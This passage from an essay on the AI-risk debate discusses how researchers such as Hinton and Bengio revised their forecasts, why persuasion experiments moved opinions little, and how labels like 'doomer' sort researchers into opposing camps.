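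The earlier test on AGI would not have shown this, because none of the three who reject extinction risk as a priority expects AGI soon. That test depends on accelerationists who expect it soon, and the best known of them are mostly investors and founders. Surveys suggest that many researchers also want faster progress, but we don't know how many expect AGI soon.

### People who changed their minds

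Another way to test the axis is to look at people who change position. If one underlying attitude explains all their views, those views should shift together, whereas separate views can change independently.

Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are the most famous cases, and both changed their forecasts. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but that he now thought it might take only years or a couple of decades. Both men became much more worried about losing control of AI. This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that the two sides of the extinction debate differ in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes.

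A line with ethics-focused researchers in the middle describes such changes badly, because it implies that someone who moves from enthusiasm to fear of extinction will pass through the ethics-focused position. Hinton and Bengio describe revising their forecasts, which doesn't require a period of thinking that bias should come first. On the two-dimensional map, they moved towards the side where people expect AGI sooner.

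Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI development. He revised his estimate of how useful extra time would be, but he already took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023 and still had high hopes for AI in medicine in 2026. A single axis would show a large move towards precaution but not how much of his outlook had stayed the same.

Such changes seem hard to bring about through argument. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast of rapid progress and an ordinary news article for comparison. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last part of the survey, and one short text is a weak test. But Koçak and colleagues point out that the experts who spent months discussing AI risk with people they disagreed with didn't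 converge much either.

New evidence may change researchers' minds more effectively than argument, since Hinton and Bengio both revised their forecasts after seeing what recent models could do. But two famous researchers are too few to show how often this happens. AI Impacts' surveys found no clear rise in estimates of extinction risk between 2016 and 2023, so most of their colleagues may not have made a similar change.

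### What labels do to the debate

Political scientists call it ideological sorting when people's opinions line up into opposing groups with little overlap. In a heavily sorted debate, we can guess someone's views on all the issues from their view on one. Bristow and colleagues warn that labels encourage sorting in debates about AI, and that sorting makes hostile conflict more likely. Opponents who all seem to think alike are easier to stereotype, and people with unusual combinations of views get less attention.

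Sorting researchers into camps also removes "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on some point. If Gebru said that a test had revealed a serious loss of control, sceptics of extinction risk would probably take it more seriously than if Yudkowsky said it. A safety researcher who criticised a biased hiring tool might convince colleagues who ignore AI ethics papers. Such statements become riskier to make once everyone expects these people to defend their own side.

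Bristow and colleagues support the warning mainly with research on other conflicts and the examples of climate change and COVID-19, where political division made it harder to respond. They don't measure how much harm labels have done in AI. But their own paper gives some sign of the tension, since they withheld several references to protect individuals. They also did not name the people who commented on it because the subject was too sensitive.

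They also found it hard to avoid labels. To explain the conflict, they call the two stereotypes "Ethics" and "Alignment" throughout, but insist that neither accurately describes a real group. Some shorthand is unavoidable, and a label such as "supports a licensing law" does little harm because it refers to one opinion. "Doomer" is more misleading because readers will attribute a forecast, a preferred pace of AI development and a political programme to someone who may have expressed only one of them.

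Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about causes and forecasts could become conflicts of identity. Researchers can test whether safeguards will keep up with more capable models, but someone who sees doubt as disloyalty has less reason to accept the result.

Sorting could also make the single axis fit better over time. If researchers who want AI to slow down came to feel they must also fear extinction, and those who doubt that danger came to feel they must oppose regulation, one axis would explain nearly all the variation in their answers. Anyone who repeats the survey over several years should therefore check whether researchers changed their opinions after new evidence about AI or after learning which opinions their side was supposed to hold.
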